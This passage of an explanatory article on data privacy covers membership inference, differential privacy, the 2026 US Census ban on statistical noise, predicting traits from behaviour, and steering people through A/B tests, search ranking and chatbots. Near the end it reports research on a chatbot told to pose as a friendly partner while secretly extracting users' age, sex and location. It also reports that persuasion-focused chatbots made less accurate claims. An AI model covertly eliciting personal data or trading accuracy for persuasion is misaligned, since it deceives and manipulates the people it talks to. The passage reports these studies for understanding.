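| The journeys of 1,100 travellers, including the target, in the same week | 0.83 | near chance |
| Earlier counts for different groups, and whether each included the target | 0.78 | near chance |
| Earlier counts for the same groups, and whether each included the target | over 0.9 | 0.99 |

With earlier counts for the same groups, the model scored 0.99 even for groups of 9,500. But the attacker already knew which groups included the target, so the model could succeed by recognising a group from its earlier counts, without detecting the target's own journeys. In *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data*, Guan, Guépin and colleagues (2024) call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows this, because a publisher has no reason to reveal who was in each group. Their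 own attack needs no such auxiliary data.

The results for groups of 100 are more worrying, because a phone company could plausibly know the journeys of a tenth of the travellers. Larger groups protected people better on average, but they didn't protect everyone equally. Even in groups of 1,000, the score exceeded 0.6 for 60% of the targets. San Francisco taxis, which have no regular routine, were generally harder to detect than London commuters.

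### Differential privacy

Differencing, reconstruction and membership inference all depend on the effect that one person's record has on the published figures. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on that effect. Let *M* be a procedure, partly random, that turns a database into a published result. *M* is differentially private if, for any two databases *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible results:

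Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

The publisher chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, e<sup>ε</sup> is about 1.105, so including Anna Keller's record can make any result at most 10.5% more likely. If an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna is in the data, seeing the result can raise that probability to at most e<sup>ε</sup> / (1 + e<sup>ε</sup>), which is 52.5%, even if the attacker knows everyone else's records.

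The usual way to do this is to add random noise to each figure. In the invented shop, 412 customers in Vermont bought glucose test strips. With ε at 0.1, the shop would add or subtract a random number whose average size is 1/ε, or 10, so it might publish 405 or 420. An error of 10 is about 2% of 412, but it would make a count of eight customers in one village useless.

The noise must be large enough to hide the biggest change that one person could make. If the engineers' employer caps each salary at €100,000 in its calculation, an ε of 0.1 requires noise averaging €1 million, while the total is only €550,000. Raising ε to 1 cuts the average noise to €100,000, which is still more than the sixth engineer earns. It also weakens the protection, letting an attacker's certainty rise from 50% to 73%. A total for only six people cannot be both accurate and well protected.

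Each further release weakens the protection, because the values of ε add up. If Anna is included in ten counts, each with an ε of 0.1, the guarantee for all ten has an ε of 1. A publisher therefore has a limited total ε to divide among the questions it wants to answer.

Much of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Dwork and colleagues show that the error differential privacy requires broadly matches the minimum needed to prevent reconstruction or membership inference. Differential privacy deliberately allows people to learn general patterns, such as a link between smoking and cancer, and apply them to anyone.

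Pyrgelis and colleagues found that differential privacy generally protected the London travellers but made the counts noticeably less useful. An attacker who trained a model on similarly noisy counts could reduce the protection by up to 83%. This is consistent with the guarantee, which only limits how much an attacker can learn.

### One trip or a whole history

A stated ε means little unless the publisher also says what the privacy guarantee covers, which may be a single trip, a day of someone's trips, or everything they ever contribute.

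Google shared with researchers weekly counts of people travelling from one area to another, based on data from 300 million Google Maps users. Google added noise with an ε of 0.66, which changes a count by about 1.5 people on average, and removed counts below 100. The researchers stated that an attacker's certainty about whether someone was in the dataset could rise by at most 16 percentage points, from 50% to 66%.

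Houssiau, Rocher and de Montjoye (2022) pointed out in *On the difficulty of achieving Differential Privacy in practice* that this is true only of someone who makes one trip. A person who makes several different trips affects several counts, and an attacker can use each one as a clue. In their simulation, an attacker who had everyone else's records could tell with 70.5% accuracy whether someone with three different trips was in the data. For someone with 32 different trips, the number one of the researchers had made in a week, the accuracy was 95.4%.

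Houssiau and colleagues also calculated a cautious guarantee for everything a user contributes. With an allowance of 70 different trips a week, ε is 70 × 0.66, or 46.2. At that value, the formula permits almost complete certainty. Over a year, ε could reach about 2,400.

Bassolas, Barbosa-Filho and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to* Houssiau and colleagues, agreed that the 16-point limit applied only to whether someone had made a particular trip in a particular week, and that they should have said this more clearly. The team, which included Google employees, added that the data used areas of about 1.3 square kilometres instead of exact locations, which would reduce the number of different trips. They also argued that no real attacker would know everyone else's movements, and maintained that the data was anonymous for all practical purposes.

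They may well be right about the practical risk, and Houssiau and colleagues accept that such an attacker is probably unrealistic when the data goes only to trusted researchers. But differential privacy is appealing because nobody has to guess what attackers know. Once a publisher relies on such a guess, the stated ε is no longer enough to show that the data is safe, and someone has to test the data against realistic attacks. This seems to be common. According to *Anonymization*, a 2024 review, most uses of differential privacy can't guarantee that no attack is possible, though they may still protect people well.

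### The American ban on noise

The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. Abowd and colleagues found that it was the only available method that both blocked reconstruction and kept the figures accurate enough to draw voting districts. The Bureau is no longer allowed to use it for new statistics. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June, bans random noise from everything the Bureau publishes.

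The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban on noise also covers swapping and synthetic data. The Bureau may now only make figures less detailed, for instance by rounding them or grouping ages, or withhold them as a last resort. It says it changed the policy out of concern that noise had made its statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. Noise did reduce accuracy, as even Ted, a privacy researcher and consultant, accepts in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*. He objects that attackers solve equations, which is far easier when every figure is exact.

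Rounding helps when few figures are published. If the company in the salary example had rounded both totals to the nearest €50,000, the sixth engineer could have earned anything up to €100,000. But rounding is another small error, so Dinur and Nissim's result applies to it too. An agency that publishes billions of overlapping counts must round them heavily or publish far fewer.

Users of the statistics expect to lose detail. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) quotes a data specialist who is worried about neighbourhood figures and thinks figures for rural communities may become unpublishable. The order has already disrupted the Bureau's work. Quinterno (2026), who coordinates North Carolina's State Data Center, reports that the Bureau has indefinitely delayed the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey.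 The Bureau plans to publish a trial set of census tables in mid-2027, which should give the first clear view of how much detail the 2030 census will lose.

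## Predicting facts about people who are not in the data

Population inference means predicting a fact about a person from patterns learned from other people. Noise can hide whether Anna Keller's record is in a dataset, but it leaves general patterns intact, and those patterns can reveal facts about her. If most people who buy glucose test strips have diabetes, anyone who sees Anna buy them can guess that she has it too. The guess depends on other customers' records, so it works equally well if Anna's record was never in the dataset, and even perfect anonymisation does not prevent it.

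### A worked example

Suppose 5% of adults have a certain illness. A shop learns from an anonymous study of volunteers that 60% of people with the illness buy a particular combination of products, compared with 6% of everyone else. The shop then looks for this combination in the purchases of 1,000 new customers, none of whom took part in the study.

| | Show the pattern | Don't show it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
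| Ill | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Not ill | 57 | 893 | 950 |
| Total | 87 | 913 | 1,000 |

The shop flags 87 people, of whom 30 are ill. A flagged customer's probability of illness rises from 5% to 30/87, or about 34%. Most of the flags are still wrong, because healthy customers are so numerous that 6% of them outnumber 60% of the ill. The shop also learns a little about the other 913 customers, whose probability of illness falls to about 2%.

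The same result follows from the odds. Before the shop looks at a customer's purchases, the odds of illness are 1 to 19. The pattern is ten times as common among ill people, so seeing it raises the odds to 10 to 19, which is again a probability of about 34%. A second pattern that was equally informative and independent of the first would raise the odds to 100 to 19, a probability of about 84%. Real patterns overlap, so the second usually raises the odds by less, but the calculation shows why long records of behaviour are so useful for prediction.

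Differential privacy, which limits the effect of any one person's record, would barely change these figures. If the study covered 100,000 people, 3,000 ill volunteers and 5,700 healthy ones would show the pattern. Adding noise with an average size of 10 to each count would typically change the share who are ill, 34%, by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

The example also shows why a high accuracy score can mislead. The shop is right about 923 of the 1,000 customers, an accuracy of 92%, but it would have been right about 950 if it had assumed that nobody was ill. The flags can still be valuable. A company that advertises a treatment only to flagged customers will reach almost seven times as many ill people per advertisement as one that picks customers at random. But only about one in three flagged customers is ill, so a doctor would not start treatment because of a flag alone.

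### Likes and incomes

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) was an early demonstration on real behavioural data. It used Facebook Likes, which users give to pages for bands, brands, politicians and the like. The researchers condensed each person's Likes into a smaller set of numbers, then used regression, a standard statistical method, to predict personal traits from them. The study covered more than 58,000 users, according to *Toward Psychoinformatics*.

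The model correctly distinguished gay from straight men in 88% of cases, African Americans from white Americans in 95%, and Democrats from Republicans in 85%. These figures measure how well it told two groups apart, not how often it would be right when it flagged someone as a member of one group. Suppose 5% of the men on a website are gay, and a test is right about 88% of the gay men and 88% of the straight men. Among 1,000 men, it would flag 44 gay men and 114 straight men as gay, so 72% of its flags would be wrong.

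Kosinski and colleagues had less success with personality. The correlations between their predictions and people's scores on a personality test ranged from 0.29 to 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, so a correlation of 0.40 means they account for only 16%. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a later meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) that found similar average correlations, between 0.29 and 0.40, for five personality traits.

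In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) used the Likes and status updates of 2,623 Americans to predict their incomes. The correlation between predicted and actual income was as high as 0.43. The Facebook data explained a further 6% to 16% of the variation in income beyond what demographics explained. A lender or advertiser would therefore learn something new from people's profiles, but most of the variation in income would remain unexplained.

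### Friends and strangers

These methods need some of the target's own behaviour. Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, investigated how much they could predict without it. They collected about 31 million posts by 13,905 Twitter users, including 927 main users and the 15 contacts each mentioned most often.

Bagrow and colleagues estimated how often an ideal program could guess the next word a user would write. They first measured entropy, the average uncertainty about that word in bits. Given a user's earlier posts, the entropy was typically about 6.6 bits, equivalent to choosing among 2<sup>6.6</sup>, or roughly 97, equally likely words, while the average user had a vocabulary of about 5,000 words. A standard formula converts the entropy into an upper limit on accuracy, which averaged about 53%.

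Bagrow and colleagues then replaced the user's own posts with those of the user's contacts. Eight or nine contacts were enough to match the accuracy achieved with the user's own history. Extrapolating to larger numbers of contacts, they estimated that accuracy could reach at most 60.8% with contacts alone and 64.0% with the contacts and the user together, so contacts alone provided about 95% of the achievable accuracy. They concluded that a platform could in principle profile people who had deleted their accounts or never joined.

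That 95% is less striking next to what strangers' posts can predict. When the researchers replaced the contacts with unrelated users, or with random posts written at about the same times, the limit was still 51.2%, because everyone uses common phrases and discusses the same news. Using the real contacts raised it by 9.6 percentage points, and adding the user's own history raised it by another 3.2. Contacts therefore accounted for about three quarters of the predictability that strangers' posts did not provide.

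The study also measured a theoretical limit on how well words can be guessed, and did not test whether a program could infer private traits. All 927 people were active users, so their friends' posts included replies to them and conversations with them. Friends' posts might reveal less about someone who had never joined.

*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, describes a similar effect in research that predicted where people would go from the movements of their friends, or of strangers who had visited the same places. Friends' movements were generally more informative, but strangers' movements sometimes gave better predictions than those of a small number of friends.

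### Why leaving the data may not help

A model that reveals something about a person may have stored that person's record or learned a pattern that applies to many people. Removing the record would help only if the model had stored it. Jayaraman and Evans designed experiments to distinguish between the two cases (*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, 2022).

Jayaraman and Evans studied attribute inference, in which an attacker knows most of someone's record and uses a model whose training data included that record to infer a missing entry. Earlier researchers had reported successful attacks. Jayaraman and Evans compared these attacks with imputation, which statisticians have long used to fill gaps in surveys. Imputation predicts the missing entry from patterns in other people's records, without using the attacked model.

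In one experiment, researchers trained a model on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which surgical procedure a patient had undergone. An attacker who had some complete records of other patients had to choose the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 in the training data. About 28% of the patients were Hispanic, so choosing at random would be right about 28 times. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

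| What the attacker uses | With 5,000 other records | With 500 | With 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Imputation and the model's answers to queries | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Imputation and access to the model's inner workings | 64% | 51% | 50% |

An attacker with 5,000 other records gained almost nothing from the model, because those records already showed the relevant patterns. An attacker with only 50 records did twice as well after looking inside the model for the ten artificial neurons, or small computing units, whose activity correlated most strongly with Hispanic ethnicity. In effect, this attacker used the model to learn things about the population that 50 records were too few to show.

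Jayaraman and Evans then tested whether removing people from the data would protect them. The attack on the model's inner workings identified an average of 39 Hispanic patients whom imputation missed. The researchers deleted these patients' records and retrained the model. On average, 23 of the 39 were still exposed, and 11 other patients had become exposed.

Differentially private training did not help either. Refusing to contribute a record would have made little difference to a person's exposure. The attack on the model's neurons was correct for 49% of the people it selected from the training data and 48% of those it selected from outside it. In a similar experiment on census records, where the attacker tried to identify Asian people, the figures were 88% and 89%.

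These experiments used ethnicity and race as stand-ins for more sensitive facts, and the attacker already knew the rest of each person's record. They show that a correct guess about someone in the training data is weak evidence of memorisation unless the same method fails on people outside the data. They don't rule out that models sometimes memorise individuals.

### Guessing from ordinary writing

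Kosinski and colleagues had to collect Likes and traits from thousands of people before they could predict anything. A large language model has learned many relevant patterns from its training text, so someone can use it to guess people's traits without collecting such a dataset.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero et al., 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" at a junction. GPT-4, then a leading model, correctly inferred that the commuter lived in Melbourne, where hook turns are common. The commuter had not named the city, and the model needed only general knowledge about Melbourne. Unlike the language-model attacks described earlier, this method does not require identifying the commuter.

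Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit users and asked nine models to infer eight attributes, including age, location, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three was right 95.2% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. The researchers checked for memorised text and found almost none beyond common quotations and web addresses. They estimated that the models were 240 times as fast as human readers, at a hundredth of the cost.

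Removing identifying details gave only partial protection. After a commercial tool deleted places, names, dates, ages and other such details from the comments, GPT-4 could still infer location with 55% accuracy, down from about 86%, because slang, local customs and other indirect clues remained.

The 85.5% accuracy figure measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful readers when the text contained useful clues. Staab and colleagues could not ask the Reddit users for the correct answers, so they read the comments themselves and treated their own conclusions as the truth. A model could score well by making the same mistakes they did. The researchers also tested only attributes they felt reasonably certain about, which left 1,066 of a possible 4,160 answers, or about a quarter. Most of the missing answers were probably harder to infer.

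Newer tests avoid some of these problems but introduce others. *SPARC* (2026) describes SynthPAI, a public collection of more than 7,800 comments written by language models playing invented people. The correct answers are known because the researchers chose each character's attributes in advance, but the comments may contain clearer clues than real ones. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 86.7% on this collection and 84.6% on another called PANDORA. Its system linked more than 98% of its guesses to the posts that support them. People could use these links to edit the few posts that reveal a trait instead of deleting their whole history, and investigators could use them to check a guess.

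These scores are close to GPT-4's result from 2023, but the tests differ, so the similarity doesn't show that progress has stopped. Models can now also make inferences from pictures. *Position* (2025) reports that in April 2025 ChatGPT users uploaded photographs of dimly lit bars and ordinary street corners, and that the chatbot often identified the location correctly. The same paper found that only 5.8% of the published work it surveyed addressed indirect inference of this kind.

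A chatbot can also ask for clues. Staab and colleagues instructed one to pose as a friendly conversation partner while secretly trying to learn a user's age, sex and location. In 224 conversations, it guessed 59.2% of these facts correctly. The users were also chatbots, told not to reveal the answers, so the result shows that the method is possible but not how well it would work on people.

### Predicting choices

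*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* introduced Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people will choose, in 2025. Its developers wanted a single model of behaviour across many tasks, since most earlier models described only one kind of task. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), they took Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of data from psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the decisions of some participants in the test data well.

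The developers also regard Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* criticises this view, because a model can reproduce people's choices without making them in the same way. The objection matters less to a company that only wants to predict what customers will choose, but it could still matter when the company changes its website or prices, since a model that has learned the wrong reasons for people's choices may fail in a new situation. Centaur's success at predicting laboratory decisions also doesn't show that a model can infer private facts such as illness or religion.

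### Is population inference a privacy violation?

Experts on differential privacy disagree with some of its critics about whether population inference violates anyone's privacy, as an argument over the 2020 US census showed especially clearly. Kenny and colleagues predicted the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina by combining the voters' surnames and addresses with census tables. The predictions were about as accurate with the Census Bureau's new, noisy tables as with the older ones, so Kenny and colleagues concluded that the noise might not protect everyone's privacy.

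Ten researchers, including Bun, Desfontaines and Dwork, replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021) that this was a serious mistake. They use the example of Mr S, a 40-year-old smoker. Because smoking causes cancer, anyone who knows that Mr S smokes can conclude that he has a raised risk. Scientists discovered the link before he was born, so the researchers argue that the discovery could not have violated his privacy. If it had, all science would count as an attack on privacy. The census noise had worked as intended, because it hid individual answers while preserving the general relationship between names, places and ethnicity.

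Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, judge whether a publication has breached someone's privacy by comparing what it reveals with what it would have revealed if the publisher had first replaced that person's record with another. Only the difference counts as a breach. They reject an older test, which compares what an attacker knows before and after publication, because it treats every useful discovery as a breach.

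Critics defend a test close to the older one. Graham Cormode, a computer scientist cited by Jayaraman and Evans, argued in 2011 that a model creates a privacy risk if it helps someone infer a personal fact more accurately, whether or not the person's record was in the data. Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, give the example of Alice, who wants to keep her HIV status private. They argue that her privacy has been breached if someone accurately infers her status from noisy statistics, even if her record was never included.

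Han and Wang define a disclosure by two conditions. First, the published figures must give a good estimate of how common the sensitive trait is among people who share the target's known attributes. Second, the trait must be much more common in that group than in the whole dataset. In the worked example above, the illness is 6.9 times as common among flagged customers, so this would be a disclosure if the threshold were five. Han and Wang prove that noise of a fixed size protects less against such disclosures as the group grows.

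Smoking and cancer can be used to compare the tests. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of people smoke, and that 15% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers develop lung cancer. The overall rate is 3.8%. An insurer who knows that Mr S smokes but has never heard of the link would put his risk at 3.8%. After reading the study, the insurer would put it at 15%, about four times as high.

Mr S has suffered no breach by Kifer and colleagues' test, because replacing one record in a large study would barely change the result. He faces a privacy risk by Cormode's standard, because the insurer can now make a better prediction about him. That prediction would count as a disclosure under Han and Wang's definition if the threshold were three.

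The critics' tests implausibly imply that the study exposed every smoker, including those born after it ended, and that the researchers could have avoided this only by concealing their discovery. Han and Wang acknowledge the conflict and conclude that if such inferences violate privacy, differential privacy cannot deliver both privacy and useful statistics. But the same would be true of any method that let people learn about smoking and cancer.

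Kifer and colleagues' test has a different weakness. It treats Mr S and Alice alike, even though the insurer learns about a risk that Mr S faces in the future, while Alice's acquaintance learns something that is already true of her and that she has chosen to keep secret. The link between smoking and cancer is also public, so Mr S can use it to decide whether to quit, whereas Alice may not know which of her habits revealed her secret.

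Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "privacy". Kifer and colleagues explain that privacy ordinarily concerns a person's control over information about themselves, whereas confidentiality concerns an organisation's ability to protect the information it has collected. They use "privacy" to mean confidentiality, as computer scientists often do. The census tables kept people's answers confidential, but a voter may still lose control over information about their ethnicity when someone uses the tables to guess it.

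Jayaraman and Evans take an intermediate view. They agree that releasing a model adds no risk if the patterns it contains are already public, since anyone could make the same inferences without it. They regard the release as a legitimate concern when the patterns are not public. Their hospital experiment supports this distinction, because the attacker who knew least about the population gained the most from the model. The distinction also matters for companies, which often keep what they learn from behavioural data private instead of publishing it as scientists do.

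Some inferences fall between general facts and personal ones. *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Ghosh and Kleinberg, 2017) studies how much differential privacy limits inferences when people's data is related. The differential privacy limit also applies to what an attacker can infer about a person if everyone's data is independent, but the attacker may be able to infer much more if the data is strongly related.

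Suppose ten housemates either all have an infection or all don't, and a publisher releases the infection count with ε set at 0.1. One person's infection implies nine others, so the effective ε is 10 × 0.1, or 1, and an attacker's certainty can rise from 50% to 73%, instead of the 52.5% possible if the infections were independent. The count formally describes a group, but it reveals nearly as much about each housemate as a personal record would. Ghosh and Kleinberg also show that a tiny increase in ε can sometimes let an attacker infer much more.

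Bun and colleagues are therefore right about the people who publish a general finding, provided that the finding doesn't depend noticeably on any one person's record. Their argument doesn't settle whether an insurer or employer may apply that finding to a particular person, such as Mr S, who pays a higher premium whether or not he took part in the study. Those who defend a moral claim to "predictive privacy" are concerned with that question.

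### Inflated claims

*Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) argues that some scholars greatly overestimate AI when they conclude that it can infer everything from everything, a conclusion that would make it pointless for the law to give special protection to sensitive data such as health or religion. The paper blames this overestimate on "conceptual overfitting", in which developers force a complicated idea such as depression or political belief to fit whatever data is easy to obtain.

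A well-known study claimed to find markers of depression in the colours of people's social media photographs. The researchers paid online workers to complete a depression questionnaire, classified them as depressed or healthy from their answers, and trained a model to predict the classification from their photographs. Doctors use such questionnaires alongside interviews, medical histories and examinations. At best, the model had learned to predict questionnaire results, which is easier than diagnosing an illness.

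Developers often train models of political belief on people who state their party on their profiles, then apply the models to people who don't. The two groups may differ in ways that make the models less accurate for the second group, and developers can't easily check because they don't know which party those people support.

Errors can also accumulate when a model bases one guess on another. Engelmann and Nissenbaum describe a system that used a phone's motion sensor to infer how its owner was moving, then inferred the owner's emotions from that movement. If each step were right 80% of the time and both had to be right, the final answer would be reliable only 64% of the time.

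Engelmann and Nissenbaum also point out that nobody has established how accurate a model must be to count as working. They ask whether 72% accuracy is enough for a model that guesses from a photograph of someone's face whether they are a Democrat or a Republican. Developers usually choose their own test data and may benefit from a high score.

This criticism is a good reason to distrust claims that a model has discovered someone's hidden identity. It is less reassuring about decision systems, because they can be profitable without being right about most people or explaining why a pattern exists. Engelmann and Nissenbaum themselves note that American insurers commonly use credit scores to help set premiums, on the theory that people who manage money well also drive safely and look after their homes. An insurer could likewise charge higher premiums to all 87 customers the shop flagged. It would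 earn money from the 30 correct predictions, and the 57 healthy customers would pay higher premiums because of an illness they don't have.

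## Influencing behaviour without knowing who anyone is

An insurer that predicts illness from shopping habits must at least know what an applicant has bought. A company that wants to change what people do may not need even that. Steering means changing people's behaviour by choosing what to show them, offer them or charge them. A company can learn how to do it from group averages alone, by repeating four steps:

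1. Show different versions of a page, feed or message to randomly chosen groups of visitors.
2. Count how many people in each group do what the company wants.
3. Keep the version with the best result and show it to everyone.
4. Make another change and test it in the same way.

Engineers call each round an A/B test. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the version they see, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the version must be the cause. The company needs to know only how many people saw each version and how many responded.

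### Two pages and two million visitors

Suppose an online shop shows each of two checkout page designs to a million anonymous visitors. With the old design, 40,000 of them (4.0%) buy something, and with the new design, 42,000 (4.2%) do.

The rates would probably differ slightly even if the designs worked equally well. The standard error measures the typical size of such chance differences:

√(0.040 × 0.960 / 1,000,000 + 0.042 × 0.958 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.00028

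This is 0.028 percentage points. The actual difference of 0.2 points is about seven times as large, which practically rules out chance.

With only a thousand visitors for each design, the standard error would be about 0.89 points, more than four times the difference the shop wants to detect. The shop would expect 40 purchases with one design and 42 with the other, and the worse design would get more purchases about four times in ten. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, the shop needs about 150,000 visitors for each design. A shop with a thousand visitors a day would need ten months to run the test, while one with ten million could finish in under an hour.

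The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of visitors, so a company with 100 times as many visitors can detect differences a tenth as large. It also gains more from each improvement it finds. Showing the better design to 100 million visitors would produce 200,000 extra purchases, while showing it to 100,000 would produce 200. Improvements can also compound. The new design raised purchases by 5%, and ten improvements of that size would raise the purchase rate from 4.0% to 6.5%, although a real shop would probably run out of easy ones.

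Differential privacy would not prevent any of this, because its noise would barely change totals this large.

The test also can't show whether the new design is good for the shop's customers. The totals could be identical whether the page is easier to use or hides the delivery charge until the last moment. Anyone enforcing a ban on manipulation would need other evidence to distinguish the two cases, and the same would be true if the shop used this method to test prices.

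### Predictions that change behaviour

Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020 for cases where using a prediction changes the behaviour being predicted. For example, a video site predicts which videos people will watch and puts them at the top of the page, which makes people more likely to watch them.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, used this idea to separate learning from steering. They start from a model's performative risk, which is its average error on the behaviour that follows once a company uses it:

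PR(θ) = E<sub>z∼D(θ)</sub>[ℓ(θ; z)]

θ is the model, D(θ) is the pattern of behaviour that results from using it, z is one person's data from that pattern, and ℓ is the size of the model's error. The model appears twice in the formula, so a company can reduce the error either by fitting the model to people's behaviour (learning) or by changing their behaviour to fit the model (steering).

Suppose the video site predicts that every visitor will choose football over drama. If 60% of them do, the prediction is wrong 40% of the time. The site then moves football to the top of the page, and 80% choose it. The same prediction is now wrong only 20% of the time, although the model has not changed.

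Performative power measures how much a company can change what people do:

P = sup<sub>f∈F</sub> (1/|U|) Σ<sub>u∈U</sub> E[dist(z(u), z<sub>f</sub>(u))]

U is the set of people who use the service, and F is the set of changes the company could make. For each person *u*, z(u) is what they do now and z<sub>f</sub>(u) is what they would do after change *f*. The formula averages the distance between the two over everyone, then takes the largest average across all the possible changes (the "sup", or supremum). If moving football to the top makes 20% of visitors switch from drama, and each switch counts as a distance of 1, the site's power is at least 0.2, since some other change might have a larger effect.

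Changes in opposite directions don't cancel out in this formula. The new checkout design might lead 0.5% of visitors to buy and stop another 0.3% from buying. Purchases would rise by only 0.2 percentage points, but the design would have changed what 0.8% of visitors did. An A/B test compares only the group averages, so it gives a minimum for performative power.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a company with little performative power can do little better than learn from existing data. In their simple model of a market, this power is greatest when a monopoly can treat each user differently, and it can fall to zero when just two companies offer perfect substitutes. Few real services are perfect substitutes, so the second result is an extreme case.

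Competition authorities usually start by defining a market and studying its prices, which is difficult when a service is free. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, investigators can instead measure performative power in clicks or any other outcome, without understanding exactly how the market works. They still have to choose which behaviour and which changes to examine, and the legal relevance of the result depends on that choice.

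### Moving a search result down one place

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this kind of power in online search. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that altered the results pages of Google and Bing. For each search, the extension randomly chose whether to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, or hide advertisements and shopping boxes. Making the change took about 40 milliseconds, too short a delay for users to notice.

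Over five months the researchers collected 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all on Google. The extension gave each participant a random number and recorded the position of each click, but not what the person searched for or which website they visited.

Google's top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result. Swapping it with the third cut its share by 27 percentage points. In every arrangement, whichever result came first received the most clicks on average. Google's original top result still received more clicks in first place than the other results did when moved there, so order alone didn't determine what people clicked.

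A competition case inspired the experiment. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. Google had moved rival services down the page and placed its own in eye-catching boxes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that adding advertisements and boxes while moving the top result down one place reduced that result's clicks by 66%. This figure comes from a small part of the data, because only 3.2% of the clicks were on pages where a shopping box would normally appear.

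The researchers recruited people they trusted, so the participants don't represent all users. But the main finding is more credible because the Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain when a result moved down two places. Steering has limits because users may notice when results get worse. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the evidence in the Commission's case, ended after a week for this reason.

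### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Changing people's political opinions is a harder test of influence than getting them to click on the second-best recipe, which doesn't change their mind about anything important. Many people fear that chatbots will change political opinions by using personal data to tailor arguments to each listener. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tests how much more persuasive this tailoring makes chatbots.

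Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who did not have a persuasive conversation. They also varied the models, their instructions and their training to find out which changes made the models more persuasive.

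| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.43 |
| Training a model with ten times as much computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, for open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, for commercial models | 0.63 |
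| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three kinds of personalisation. They told the model what the listener initially thought and why, trained it on earlier conversations and these details, or used the details to choose its replies. Some versions also included nine facts about the listener, such as age, sex and political party. None of these methods added more than one point.

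The reward model worked without personal details. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Other people's pooled reactions determined which reply each new person saw. The method raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the older version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

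The gap was smaller for commercial models, where the reward model added little more than personalisation did. Even a chatbot without a profile could respond to what people wrote during the conversation, so the experiments show only that knowing someone's details in advance adds little to talking with them, not that tailoring is useless. They also didn't test detailed records of behaviour, such as years of purchases.

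A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Persuasive chatbots were often less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. Only 62% of those claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

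Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot using the best combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points on average. That is a large effect, but they paid people to take part. Participants could leave after two exchanges but usually stayed for about seven, so they seem to have found the conversations interesting. It is unclear how many people would choose to argue about politics with a chatbot without being paid.

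### Reordering social media feeds

A social media feed can reach people who would never seek out a political argument. Platforms commonly rank posts by how likely each user is to click, reply or otherwise engage, which can favour hostile posts. Milli and colleagues, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), asked Twitter users how they felt after reading individual tweets. Compared with tweets shown in chronological order, those chosen by the engagement algorithm left users feeling warmer towards their own political side and colder towards the other. 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026) describes a study of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter), which concluded that the platform's algorithm tends to promote posts that provoke anger.

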